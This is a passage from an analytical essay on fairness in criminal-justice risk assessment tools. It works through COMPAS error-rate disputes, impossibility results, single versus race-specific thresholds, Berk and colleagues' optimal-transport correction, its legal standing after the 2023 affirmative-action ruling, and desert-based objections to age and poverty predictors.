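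Bao, Zhou and colleagues add in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the two-year window includes arrests after a case had closed, although a bail judge is concerned with what happens before trial. They argue that the data are a poor fit for testing new fairness methods, though computer scientists have used them heavily to do so.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measures mattered. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the definitions in the confusion table to prove that these measures were bound to conflict.

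Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that Np of them reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Multiplying the two gives the total number of false alarms. Dividing that total by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

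FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two terms are equal, and the false positive rate depends only on the base rate. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
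| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The group with the higher base rate has a higher false alarm rate because the tool flags more of its members and the false alarms are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. This can happen even if nobody treats the groups differently. Berk and colleagues' hypothetical example of men and women on parole shows the same conflict in reverse, with equal error rates leading to unequal predictive values.

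A developer can still choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova considered lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the level for White defendants while keeping the predictive values equal. This would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to about 70 percent, so the tool would have missed most of those who reoffended. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, which a county can do by setting a different cut-off for each race.

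She also calculated how the gap could affect sentences. Suppose a court gives no jail time to everyone with a low score and 12 months to everyone with a higher score. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in jail time between Black and White defendants would be 12 months times the difference in false positive rates, which with ProPublica's figures is 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Before any adjustment, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County had 2.6 times the odds of a medium or high score that White non-reoffenders had. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they still had 1.7 times the odds.

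### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that the conflict comes from forcing a detailed score into a yes-or-no forecast. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, two of whom also worked on the New York bail study, proved that it does not. They considered three conditions on the scores themselves:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend.
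- Balance among non-reoffenders: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance among reoffenders: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of people who reoffend. A group of 100 people of whom 30 reoffend has scores that total 30. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Then, for a group with base rate p,

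(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.6. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, non-reoffenders must then average 0.40, and in a group with a base rate of 0.3, they must average 0.17. The averages can match only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

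Neither exception helps much, because no tool comes close to perfect prediction and base rates usually differ. Even when base rates are equal, the theorem guarantees only that some scoring method meets all three conditions, and that method may be useless, as giving everyone the same score would be. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a county cannot avoid the problem by accepting approximate equality, because all three conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the forecasts nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's estimates.

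Newer data show similar gaps. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on records from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. To find out whether differences between groups could be due to chance, Joshi split the data into 250 parts and tested each model on each part in turn, after training it on the other 249. This gave 250 estimates of each error rate for each race.

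The false positive rate was higher for Black people in all four models, by 4.2 to 8.8 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant. In three of the models, White reoffenders were also more likely than Black reoffenders not to be flagged, by about 2 to 3 points. The training sets overlapped almost completely, so these results may be less certain than the tests indicate. Statistical significance is also evidence only that a gap exists, and Chouldechova's identity makes some gap likely wherever base rates differ, so a significant result does not show that a developer did anything wrong. The size of the gap is more informative, and it was well below the 21 points in ProPublica's data.

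Joshi's logistic regression also failed a test of equal calibration. A tool can therefore fail both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's.

### One threshold or two

Setting a different cut-off for each race would conflict with the idea that people with the same forecast are similarly situated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues formalized this conflict for bail. They assumed that officials want to prevent violent crime but also count each detention as a harm, c, measured in violent crimes. If officials would jail five people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.2. Jailing someone with a 25 percent risk then has an expected net benefit of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, while jailing someone with a 15 percent risk has an expected net loss of 0.05. The best rule is therefore to jail everyone above 20 percent and nobody below, regardless of race.

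If officials also require equal false positive rates, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each race. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a court might jail White defendants at a risk of 10 percent or more and Black defendants at 20 percent or more. The court would then jail a White man with a 15 percent risk and release a Black man with the same risk, solely because of their race. Equalizing the false negative rates as well can require a lottery among people of the same race and risk, as in a method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016.

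To estimate the cost, Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's data and built their own model of the risk of an arrest for violence, without using race. They then simulated rules that each jailed 30 percent of defendants. A single threshold jailed 32 percent of the Black defendants who had no later arrest for violence and 14 percent of the White ones. They compared it with three rules meant to reduce such disparities:

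| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If a county that jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants equalized false positive rates, it would jail about 42 people whom the single threshold would have released, and release 42 riskier people instead. The 7 percent increase applies only to violent crime by released defendants, a fraction of all violent crime. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects and treats a month in jail as equally harmful for everyone, although some defendants would lose a job or custody of a child.

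Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such estimates overstate the cost of fairness. They compared Black people with otherwise similar people of other races in the COMPAS data and found a gap of 12 to 19 percent. They describe it in one place as a gap in risk scores and in another as a gap in recidivism rates. The difference matters because a calibrated tool would reproduce a gap in recorded recidivism without adding bias.

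Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk category in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's forecasts. They conclude that such models amplify bias. Some amplification is a side effect of using a cut-off. If everyone in one group had a 55 percent risk and everyone in another had a 45 percent risk, a cut-off of 50 percent would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

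They then adjusted the model until it flagged Black people and others at nearly the same rate. Accuracy at predicting rearrest fell by 31 percent for Black people and 5 percent for others. In the usual terms, which are the reverse of the article's, the errors changed as follows:

| | False alarms before | False alarms after | Missed reoffenders before | Missed reoffenders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
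| Black people | 63 | 2 | 107 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 27 | 1 | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model wrongly flagged almost nobody, with 87 fewer false alarms, but it missed 190 more reoffenders. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report equivalent results when they required equal error rates instead of equal rates of flagging.

They do not deny these losses, but they argue that the losses are measured against rearrest, and that the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A model that predicts arrests less well might therefore predict crime just as well, or better. They also argue that a developer can usually find an equally accurate model with smaller racial disparities.

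Both points weaken the estimate of a 7 percent increase in violent crime, but neither shows that the true increase is zero. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, so nobody can show that the 190 additional missed reoffenders were mostly products of biased policing. The possibility of a better model is more useful in practice, because a county can look for one before it considers separate thresholds.

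### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a case for considering error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive value concerns what an official should believe about a person, while error rates bear more directly on how the official should treat that person, and that fairness is mainly about treatment. Criminal courts would rather acquit several guilty people than convict one innocent person. Striking that balance differently for two racial groups would give less weight to one group's interests. Hellman therefore compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5. Among White defendants it produced 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of about 0.8. Hellman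 treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness rather than as proof.

The difference in error rates is hard to interpret because the journalists used the same cut-off for both groups. A Black defendant and a White defendant who each scored 5, the lowest score flagged, had roughly the same chance of reoffending. The trade-off between false alarms and missed offenders at the cut-off was therefore about the same for both groups. The overall error rates differed because a larger share of Black defendants scored well above the cut-off.

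The philosopher Brian Hedden tries to show in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates can arise when nobody has been unfair to anyone. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a label that correctly gives its chance of landing heads. A forecaster reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50 percent. The following numbers are a simple version of the example:

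| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with a high chance of heads | 10 at 90% | 10 at 60% |
| Coins with a low chance of heads | 10 at 10% | 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Expected false positive rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People in Room B whose coins land tails are four times as likely to get a false forecast of heads. Yet the forecaster used the best possible evidence about each coin and ignored which room it was in. The base rates are also equal, so the gap arises entirely because Room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, and that calibration within groups is the only standard statistical criterion it might require.

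An obvious objection is that offenders differ from the coins in the example. The coins' labels give their true chances, and no one rigged the coins in either room. A risk score is an estimate based on records that the police helped to create, and the groups differ partly because of past discrimination. Hedden can accept all this, because he distinguishes an unfair forecast from a fair forecast that officials use unjustly or that reflects an unjust society. The example still shows that a gap in error rates is not enough to prove a forecast unfair. A critic would also have to show that the scores were wrong about Black defendants, or that the tool left out evidence in their favor.

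Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* (2020) that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate is an average over people with very different records, so it does not give any one person's chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. COMPAS gives a Black man and a White man with the same predictors the same score, even though their groups' false positive rates are 45 and 23 percent.

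A group's false positive rate can also fall without helping the people the tool wrongly flagged. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,640 Black residents for trivial offenses, and COMPAS had correctly given all of them low scores. The number of Black non-reoffenders would have risen from 1,795 to 3,435, and their false positive rate would have fallen from 45 percent to 23 percent, the same as for White defendants. The 805 people wrongly flagged would have been no better off, and 1,640 more people would have been arrested.

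Equal calibration is just as easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who jails anyone with a risk score above 30 percent but wants to release every White defendant. In each racial group, one in five people reoffends. The official uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores White defendants' records and gives them all 20 percent. Every score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet only Black defendants go to jail. So Northpointe could not prove that COMPAS was fair by showing that its scores meant the same thing for both races.

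Long's conclusion still seems too strong. The false positive rate measures how a policy's mistakes fall on people who would not have reoffended, though it does not show whether a forecast is fair. A county has good reason to care if those mistakes fall mostly on one race, and it can respond without setting a different threshold for each race. In Chouldechova's formula, the racial gap in punishment is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the lenient treatment. If a high score led to 6 months in jail instead of 12, the gap between Black and White non-reoffenders would shrink from about two and a half months to a little over one. If it led to supervision in the community instead, nobody would go to jail because of a false positive.

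Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that treating similar individuals similarly and treating groups equally are compatible in principle, since both can rest on the egalitarian idea that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for. Dwork and colleagues' condition requires someone to decide how similar two people are, and that decision can take injustice into account. If a county believes that discrimination has raised the recorded risk of Black defendants from 10 to 20 percent, it could count a Black defendant at 20 percent and a White defendant at 10 percent as alike. Using a separate threshold for each race would then treat like cases alike. A county that believes the recorded difference reflects a real difference in danger would use one threshold and would have no reason to expect equal error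 rates.

Binns is right that the two standards need not reflect conflicting principles, but a judge whose two defendants have the same 15 percent forecast still has to decide whether to apply one threshold or two. Under his argument, that choice depends on why the base rates differ. If a county can't tell how much of the difference comes from policing and how much from behavior, it doesn't know which defendants are similarly situated.

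## Scoring Black offenders as if they were White

A county could compare offenders by their rank within their own racial group without having to explain why Black and White records differ. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) propose giving a Black offender the forecast of a White offender who holds the same rank among White offenders. A man with more prior arrests than 80 percent of Black offenders would be compared with a White offender with more prior arrests than 80 percent of White offenders, even if the two numbers of arrests differ. They take no position on how much of the difference in records comes from police bias. They assume only that White offenders as a group have an advantage, and they want a tool that people on both sides of that question could accept.

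### Whose treatment sets the standard

A demand to treat two groups equally leaves open which group's treatment everyone should get. Fisher and Kadane, in *Empirically Based Sentencing Guidelines and Ethical Considerations*, raised this problem in 1983. They were writing about sentencing guidelines that, like the federal parole table, took their ranges from past decisions. A simple model of those decisions is

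S = a + bR + cI + e

S is the length of the sentence, R is the prior record, I is 0 for Black defendants and 1 for White defendants, and e is everything else. The numbers a, b and c are estimates from past cases.

Leaving race out of the model does not remove its influence. If judges were harsher on Black defendants, who also had longer records, some of that harshness would appear in the model as an effect of the records. The guidelines would then overstate how much a long record should add to a sentence. Fisher and Kadane instead include race when estimating the model, then use the same value of I for everyone.

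Suppose that for the same crime and record, judges gave White defendants 24 months on average and Black defendants 30. Setting I to 1 gives everyone 24 months, 0 gives everyone 30, and ½ gives everyone 27. All three guidelines are racially neutral, and past data cannot show which is right. Fisher and Kadane call the choice an inescapable ethical decision. They would rather have derived sentences from ethical principles.

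Berk and colleagues choose the White baseline because using the Black one would achieve equality by making White offenders worse off. They acknowledge that other baselines are possible, such as White and Asian offenders from affluent zip codes. But a model trained only on offenders from affluent areas might not account for a risk factor such as gang membership, which matters mainly in poorer areas.

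### Training on White offenders only

The first step is to train the classifier on White offenders alone. Berk and colleagues argue that over-policing is unlikely to have inflated these offenders' records or later arrests, so the classifier can't learn that bias from them.

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, had tried this step with data on 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing at which a magistrate reads the charges and decides whether to release the defendant. After release, police arrested 7 percent of the White defendants and 11 percent of the Black defendants for a violent crime. The share forecast to have such an arrest depended heavily on the method:

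| Method | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everyone | 12% | 12% |
| Train on White defendants only | 9% | 16% |
| The same, with the square root of each Black defendant's prior arrests | 9% | 21% |
| Train on White defendants only, giving violent arrests less weight | 3% | 5% |

Training on White defendants produced a gap between Black and White defendants that the ordinary method did not. Berk and Elzarka warn that small changes in a model's settings can move such figures by several points, so the gap may be partly accidental. They then tried to discount Black defendants' records by taking square roots, so that nine prior arrests became three. This widened the gap because more Black defendants were forecast to be violent, perhaps because the classifier had been trained on the original counts. Giving violent arrests less weight in training nearly closed the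 gap, but the tool then missed about nine in ten of the people in each group who were later arrested for violence.

The 2021 study also used 300,000 arraignments. Magistrates had released all of the people arraigned, and the researchers followed them for 21 months. The study forecast only whether police would arrest someone for a violent crime. Of about 70 possible predictors, the researchers kept 21, mostly counts of current charges and of prior arrests for serious crimes. They dropped race, zip code, marital status, employment, juvenile records and minor arrests, which critics might consider biased or unfair to use. They treated a missed violent offender as eight times as bad as a false alarm.

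Even with these precautions, the White-trained classifier gave the two groups different results. The table combines the study's figures with the counts for Black offenders in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, an earlier paper on the same problem:

| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to have a violent arrest | 28% | 41% |
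| Had a violent arrest | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 44% | 36% |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong | 85% | 82% |

The eight-to-one weighting explains why forecasts of violence far outnumbered violent arrests in both groups. Berk and colleagues attribute the racial gap in forecasts to the predictors, because the classifier's training data included no Black offenders. Black offenders were younger on average, had faced their first adult charge at an earlier age and had more prior arrests for violence. The forecast rate and the recorded arrest rate were both about one and a half times as high for Black offenders as for White offenders.

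The earlier paper describes an attempt to remove the gap by reweighting. Each Black offender received a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that someone with the same predictors is White. A Black offender with p = 0.6 has a weight of 1.5, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. In the reweighted table, the share of Black offenders with a forecast of violence fell from 41 to 29 percent, and the false positive rate fell from 38 to 26 percent. The weights changed how much each person counted in these rates but did not change anyone's forecast. The paper calls this use of the weights a diagnosis and not a remedy.

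### Moving the records

Optimal transport changes the forecasts themselves, by replacing each Black offender's predictors before the classifier uses them. If X is a Black offender's list of predictor values and T(X) is its replacement, the method looks for the rule T that minimizes

E[‖X − T(X)‖²]

on the condition that the replacements, taken together, have the same distribution as White offenders' records. The double bars mean the distance between two records, and E is the average over all Black offenders. The rule therefore makes the two groups' records match while changing each record as little as possible.

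Berk and colleagues illustrate this with five values in one group (6, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and five in the other (10, 12, 15, 20 and 30). Pairing them in order moves 6 to 10, 10 to 12 and 25 to 30, and leaves 15 and 20 unchanged. The squared moves add up to 16 + 4 + 25 = 45. Leaving 10 unchanged and moving 6 to 12 would raise the total to 36 + 25 = 61. With a single predictor, pairing in order always gives the smallest total, which is why the method compares people at the same place in each distribution.

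With several predictors, offenders cannot be ranked in a single order, so a computer searches for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. In the researchers' example, a Black offender is 18, has three prior arrests for robbery and was first arrested at 14. He might receive the values of a White offender who is 20, has one prior robbery arrest and was first arrested at 16. Each of the three numbers changes by two, so the squared distance is 12. This calculation treats two years of age and two robbery arrests as equal changes. Analysts could rescale the predictors, but they would then have to decide how many years count as much as one robbery arrest, the same kind of judgment that Dwork and colleagues' distance between offenders requires.

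The search covers every possible pair of Black and White offenders. The researchers' computer ran out of memory at 5,000 cases per group, so they used 4,000. A county also can't repeat the search for every new arrest. The researchers therefore trained a random forest for each of the 21 predictors to estimate the value the search would have given a new person, a step they call smoothing.

The White-trained classifier then scores the replacement record, and calibration on White offenders determines which outcomes go into the prediction set. White offenders keep their own records throughout. With 95 percent coverage, the sets were:

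| Prediction set | White offenders | Black offenders, transported | Black offenders, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both outcomes | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The first two columns almost have to match, for mathematical reasons. If two groups have the same distribution of records and one classifier scores them both, their forecasts must also have the same distribution. The match confirms that the computation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the method is fair.

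Smoothing brought back part of the difference. About 4 percent more of the Black offenders, or 160 of the 4,000, had a set with both outcomes. The effect depends on what magistrates do with such a set. If they jailed everyone whose set included a violent arrest, they would jail 42 percent of White offenders and 46 percent of Black offenders. Berk and colleagues suggest that magistrates could instead wait for more information.

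### Internal and external fairness

Equal forecasts satisfy what Berk and colleagues call prediction parity, which requires the same share of each group to receive each forecast. Anyone with the forecasts can check whether this holds. The researchers admit that prediction parity is not enough, because a magistrate who decided by flipping a coin would also achieve it.

Other standards, such as equal error rates, also depend on what offenders did after release. Analysts can measure internal fairness by comparing forecasts with recorded arrests. But the researchers want to score Black offenders as if they were White, and the records show what happened when the police treated them as Black. To measure external fairness, analysts would have to compare the forecasts with the arrests that would have followed release if the police had treated each Black offender like a similarly situated White one,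 and nobody can observe those arrests.

Berk and colleagues prove that internal results would carry over to external fairness under two assumptions, which they consider unrealistic. One is that a Black offender's replacement record is exactly the record he would have had as a White man. With a single predictor, this means that Black offenders would rank in the same order on it if they had all been White. Suppose one Black man has four prior arrests and another has six, but police have paid more attention to the second man because he is Black and has a relative in prison. If both had been White, the first might still have had four arrests and the second only one. The map would still rank the second man higher, because it does not take the relative into account.

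The other assumption is that no unrecorded factor affects both a person's record and the chance of a later arrest. A neighborhood with many gang conflicts or many police patrols could easily affect both. More data would not settle whether either assumption is true, because no dataset can record the same person's life both as a Black person and as a White person.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, faces the same obstacle. It requires that a person would have received the same forecast if they had been of another race, after accounting for everything in their record that race would have changed. To work this out, analysts draw a diagram of causes, which might show that race affects police stops and police stops affect arrests. Berk and colleagues think the assumptions behind such diagrams are hard to defend. Their own method needs no diagram, but it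 guarantees counterfactual fairness only if the replacement record is the one the offender would have had. Lucas De Lara and colleagues (2021) combined the two ideas by using transport to construct the counterfactual record. Berk and colleagues object that this version does not distinguish unfair disparities from other disparities.

### Same record, different forecast

A White 18-year-old with three robbery arrests is scored on those facts, while a Black 18-year-old with the same history may be scored as a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest. This violates the simplest account of equal treatment, which requires the same facts to produce the same forecast. *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing* raises a similar worry that any correction based on race may itself violate the norm against discrimination it is meant to uphold.

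The best reply is that if the police stop young Black men more often, three arrests may be weaker evidence about a Black man than about a White one. But even Fisher and Kadane, who saw no way to avoid choosing a racial baseline for sentences, called changing prior records to White values "a rather extreme form of affirmative action".

The "minorities-as-whites" algorithm in Yang and Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) also learns only from White defendants, but it scores everyone on their actual record, so the two 18-year-olds would get the same forecast. Black defendants would still get higher forecasts on average if they had longer records. Yang and Dobbie do not consider this gap unwarranted, although they accept that discrimination may have lengthened some records. They knew of no government that gave a prior conviction a different meaning depending on the offender's race.

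A Black man's percentile among Black arrestees also depends on who else the police arrest. Suppose he has more prior arrests than 80 of 100 Black arrestees, and White arrestees at the same percentile have one prior arrest. The police then arrest another 100 Black people, none with prior arrests, for trivial offenses. He now ranks above 180 of 200, so he is compared with White arrestees at the 90th percentile, who might have two prior arrests. His forecast gets worse because the police arrested more Black people for trivial offenses, although the correction is meant to offset the effect of such arrests.

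### Accuracy in an unequal world

The correction can also make forecasts of violent arrests less accurate. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate for White offenders, they would average 7.5 percent. After transport, they would average 7.5 percent for Black offenders too, although the police arrested 11.3 percent of them for violence. The prediction sets have the same weakness, because calibration on White offenders guarantees 95 percent coverage for White offenders but not for Black offenders whose later arrests follow a different pattern.

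Berk and colleagues accept that their approach may lose calibration. They argue that a tool's predictions should not have to match arrests that partly reflect unfair policing, and that no tool can fix what happens after release. The earlier paper on reweighting acknowledges that a similar correction might underestimate Black offenders' risk, and adds that some people might consider this just.

That reply is convincing only for the part of the gap that policing creates. The researchers themselves attribute the high number of Black victims and perpetrators in recent shootings to easy access to guns and long-standing problems in disadvantaged neighborhoods, not to racist policing. Transport removes the whole difference in recorded predictors, whatever its cause. Berk and Elzarka ask what such discounts would mean for victims. In 2018 their city had about 350 homicides, and 92 percent of the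 victims were Black.

A narrower correction would keep differences that reflect behavior. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, remove only the differences in predictors between White and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct before trial. For example, if Black defendants who would stay out of trouble have longer records than White defendants who would also stay out of trouble, their method removes that difference. But courts observe misconduct only among the defendants they release, so the researchers have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

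### Whether anyone loses

Berk and colleagues say that their method can be a Pareto improvement for racial groups, meaning that it makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. They don't make this claim about individuals. Black offenders as a group get more favorable forecasts than the White-trained classifier would otherwise give them, and White offenders' forecasts stay the same.

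Some Black offenders could still end up worse off, because the map has to reproduce the whole White distribution, including its worst records. In the five-number illustration, the person with 25 moves to 30. If those numbers were prior arrests, he would be scored as if he had five more arrests than he actually had.

The claim about White offenders holds only relative to a tool trained on White offenders. In Berk and Elzarka's experiment, switching from a tool trained on everyone to one trained on White offenders lowered the share of White defendants with a forecast of violence from 12 to 9 percent. With other data, the same switch could raise that share. Decisions about White defendants can also change even if their forecasts stay the same. A county that kept its jail population constant would have to detain other people in place of the Black defendants it released, and some of them would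 be White.

### Equal protection after 2023

American courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, requiring the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2021 Berk and colleagues thought their method might survive this test. They also noted that a plaintiff in federal court must show a real injury, which could be difficult for a White defendant whose forecast had not changed. The defendant could answer that unequal treatment is itself an injury.

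Other scholars were also hopeful at the time. Meyn, a law professor, examined race-conscious risk assessment in light of court decisions he considered favorable to racial remedies in criminal law. *Reprogramming Fairness* proposed modeling sentencing algorithms on affirmative action in higher education.

The Supreme Court rejected that model on June 29, 2023. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it held by six votes to three that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unconstitutional, according to a summary on JD Supra. According to a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*, the Court found that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure and their racial categories were too broad. It also found that the universities used race as a stereotype and as a negative for some applicants,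 and that their programs had no logical end point.

Transport would do better than the admissions programs on some of these points. Officials can measure whether forecasts are equal. The correction would also end without a deadline, because transport makes only the smallest change needed to give the two groups' records the same distribution, and would change nothing once the distributions matched. A magistrate can also release one defendant without jailing another, whereas a university that admits one applicant has one fewer place for the rest.

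The objections about stereotypes and broad categories are harder to answer. A Black man from a lightly policed suburb gets the same correction as a Black man with an identical record from a heavily policed city block. The county would be using the men's race to assume how the police had treated them.

The *Texas Law Review* note discusses a close parallel in how courts often estimate a victim's lost earnings, using tables that differ by race. In one case, an expert multiplied a Native American man's lost income by 0.58 because Native American men earned 58 percent as much as White men. The note argues that the 2023 ruling makes such calculations unconstitutional, even if the statistics are accurate and nobody intends harm. Transport is meant to help the disadvantaged group, but it also changes a person's numbers because of race, and the Supreme Court does not officially apply a more lenient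 test to well-intentioned racial classifications.

Training only on White offenders may be easier to defend than transport, which requires using a person's race at the moment of prediction. Before the ruling, Yang and Dobbie argued that sorting past cases by race does not trigger strict scrutiny, provided that people with identical records get identical scores. They thought using race at the moment of prediction might be treated differently. *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts* draws a similar distinction in health care after the ruling. Courts strictly limit decisions based on a person's race, even when the purpose is to reduce injustice, but they are much less strict about pursuing the same goals without classifying anyone by race.

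Johnson (2025) describes campaigners using the ruling against race-conscious measures in workplaces, schools and housing, so a county that adopted transport should expect a lawsuit. The county would probably lose. It would be legally safer to look for an equally accurate formula that had a smaller racial gap and never used a defendant's race. But the two 18-year-olds with three robbery arrests would then get the same forecast, even if the police had stopped one of them far more often.

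## Desert and individual judgment

People who believe punishment should match what an offender deserves think a sentence should not depend on a forecast at all, so equalizing forecasts between races would not satisfy them. On this view, two offenders are alike if they committed equally serious crimes and are equally to blame, whatever they might do next year. Statistical definitions of fairness leave this view out. Berk and colleagues surveyed such definitions in 2017 but did not try to relate them to philosophy or law, partly because they felt they lacked the expertise.

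### Two burglars

Suppose two men, aged 19 and 38, plan a warehouse burglary together, carry it out and split the proceeds. Each has one earlier conviction for theft. A risk assessment tool will almost certainly rate the younger man as the greater risk. The PSA's new-arrest scale would give him two points for his age and the older man none. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) found that age alone could explain almost 60 percent of the variation in COMPAS's violence score, substantially more than criminal history, sex or race.

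Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In 2005, the Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, and in 2012 it barred mandatory life sentences without parole for those crimes. It reasoned that adolescents are less to blame than adults and more likely to reform. According to *Making the Sentencing Case* (2022), the Court relied partly on evidence that young people are less able to consider the consequences of their actions. The rulings cover only crimes committed before age 18, but the reasons for them still largely apply at 19, and several states have more lenient rules for adult offenders under 21 or 25.

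The impulsiveness that lowers the younger burglar's blame also raises his risk. This gives a judge who wants to prevent crime a reason to lengthen his sentence, and a judge who wants to punish according to desert a reason to shorten it. Actual sentences show no consensus. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a meta-analysis of about 60 studies, in which older offenders received longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies and shorter ones in 57 percent.

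Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge may weigh both risk and blame, but they worry that risk scores hide the conflict between the two. "High risk" sounds like a judgment of character, so a judge may take a high score as a sign of wickedness when most of it comes from the offender's age. They compare this with a 1977 Florida case in which the trial judge accepted that a man's mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because his crime was so horrific. Florida's supreme court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the features that made the crime horrific. Stevenson and Slobogin want courts to see which factors contribute most to each score. A judge sentencing the two burglars would then know that their scores differ only because of their ages.

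### Poverty, family and sex

Age is one of several predictors that have little to do with blame. Sonja Starr's *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) describes a Missouri point score that rated defendants from −8 to 7, with higher scores for better prospects. An unemployed high school dropout scored three points lower than an employed graduate, and a defendant under 22 scored three points lower than one over 45. Having been to prison lowered the score by only one point, and the seriousness of the current crime did not count. A jobless 20-year-old dropout with no criminal record could not score above 1, which Missouri classed as "average". Other tools assign higher risk to people whose parents had criminal records, or to men than to otherwise identical women.

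Starr argues that using such predictors to set prison terms is discrimination presented in scientific language. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the state had argued that a probationer who lost his job and could not pay a fine was more likely to commit crimes. The Supreme Court refused to let the state treat poverty as a sign of danger, and Starr thinks the same reasoning rules out employment and education as predictors. She adds that longer sentences for poor defendants would fall mostly on communities that already have the most people in prison, and would suggest to them that the system is rigged. She would still let judges consider risk as well as desert, if they based their view of risk on criminal conduct or an assessment of the individual.

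The criminologist Michael Tonry objects on principle to lengthening a sentence because of something the offender can't help, such as age or sex. This principle needs some refinement, because leniency toward a young burglar leaves an older one with a longer sentence for being older, which he can't help either. A supporter of desert can answer that the younger man's immaturity affected the burglary itself and so bears on how much he is to blame for it, whereas a forecast of his risk concerns crimes he has not committed. On this view, a fact should affect the sentence only if it bears on blame for the crime. Starr notes that people who base punishment on desert often count youth, mental illness and social disadvantage in an offender's favor, although all three can raise a risk score.

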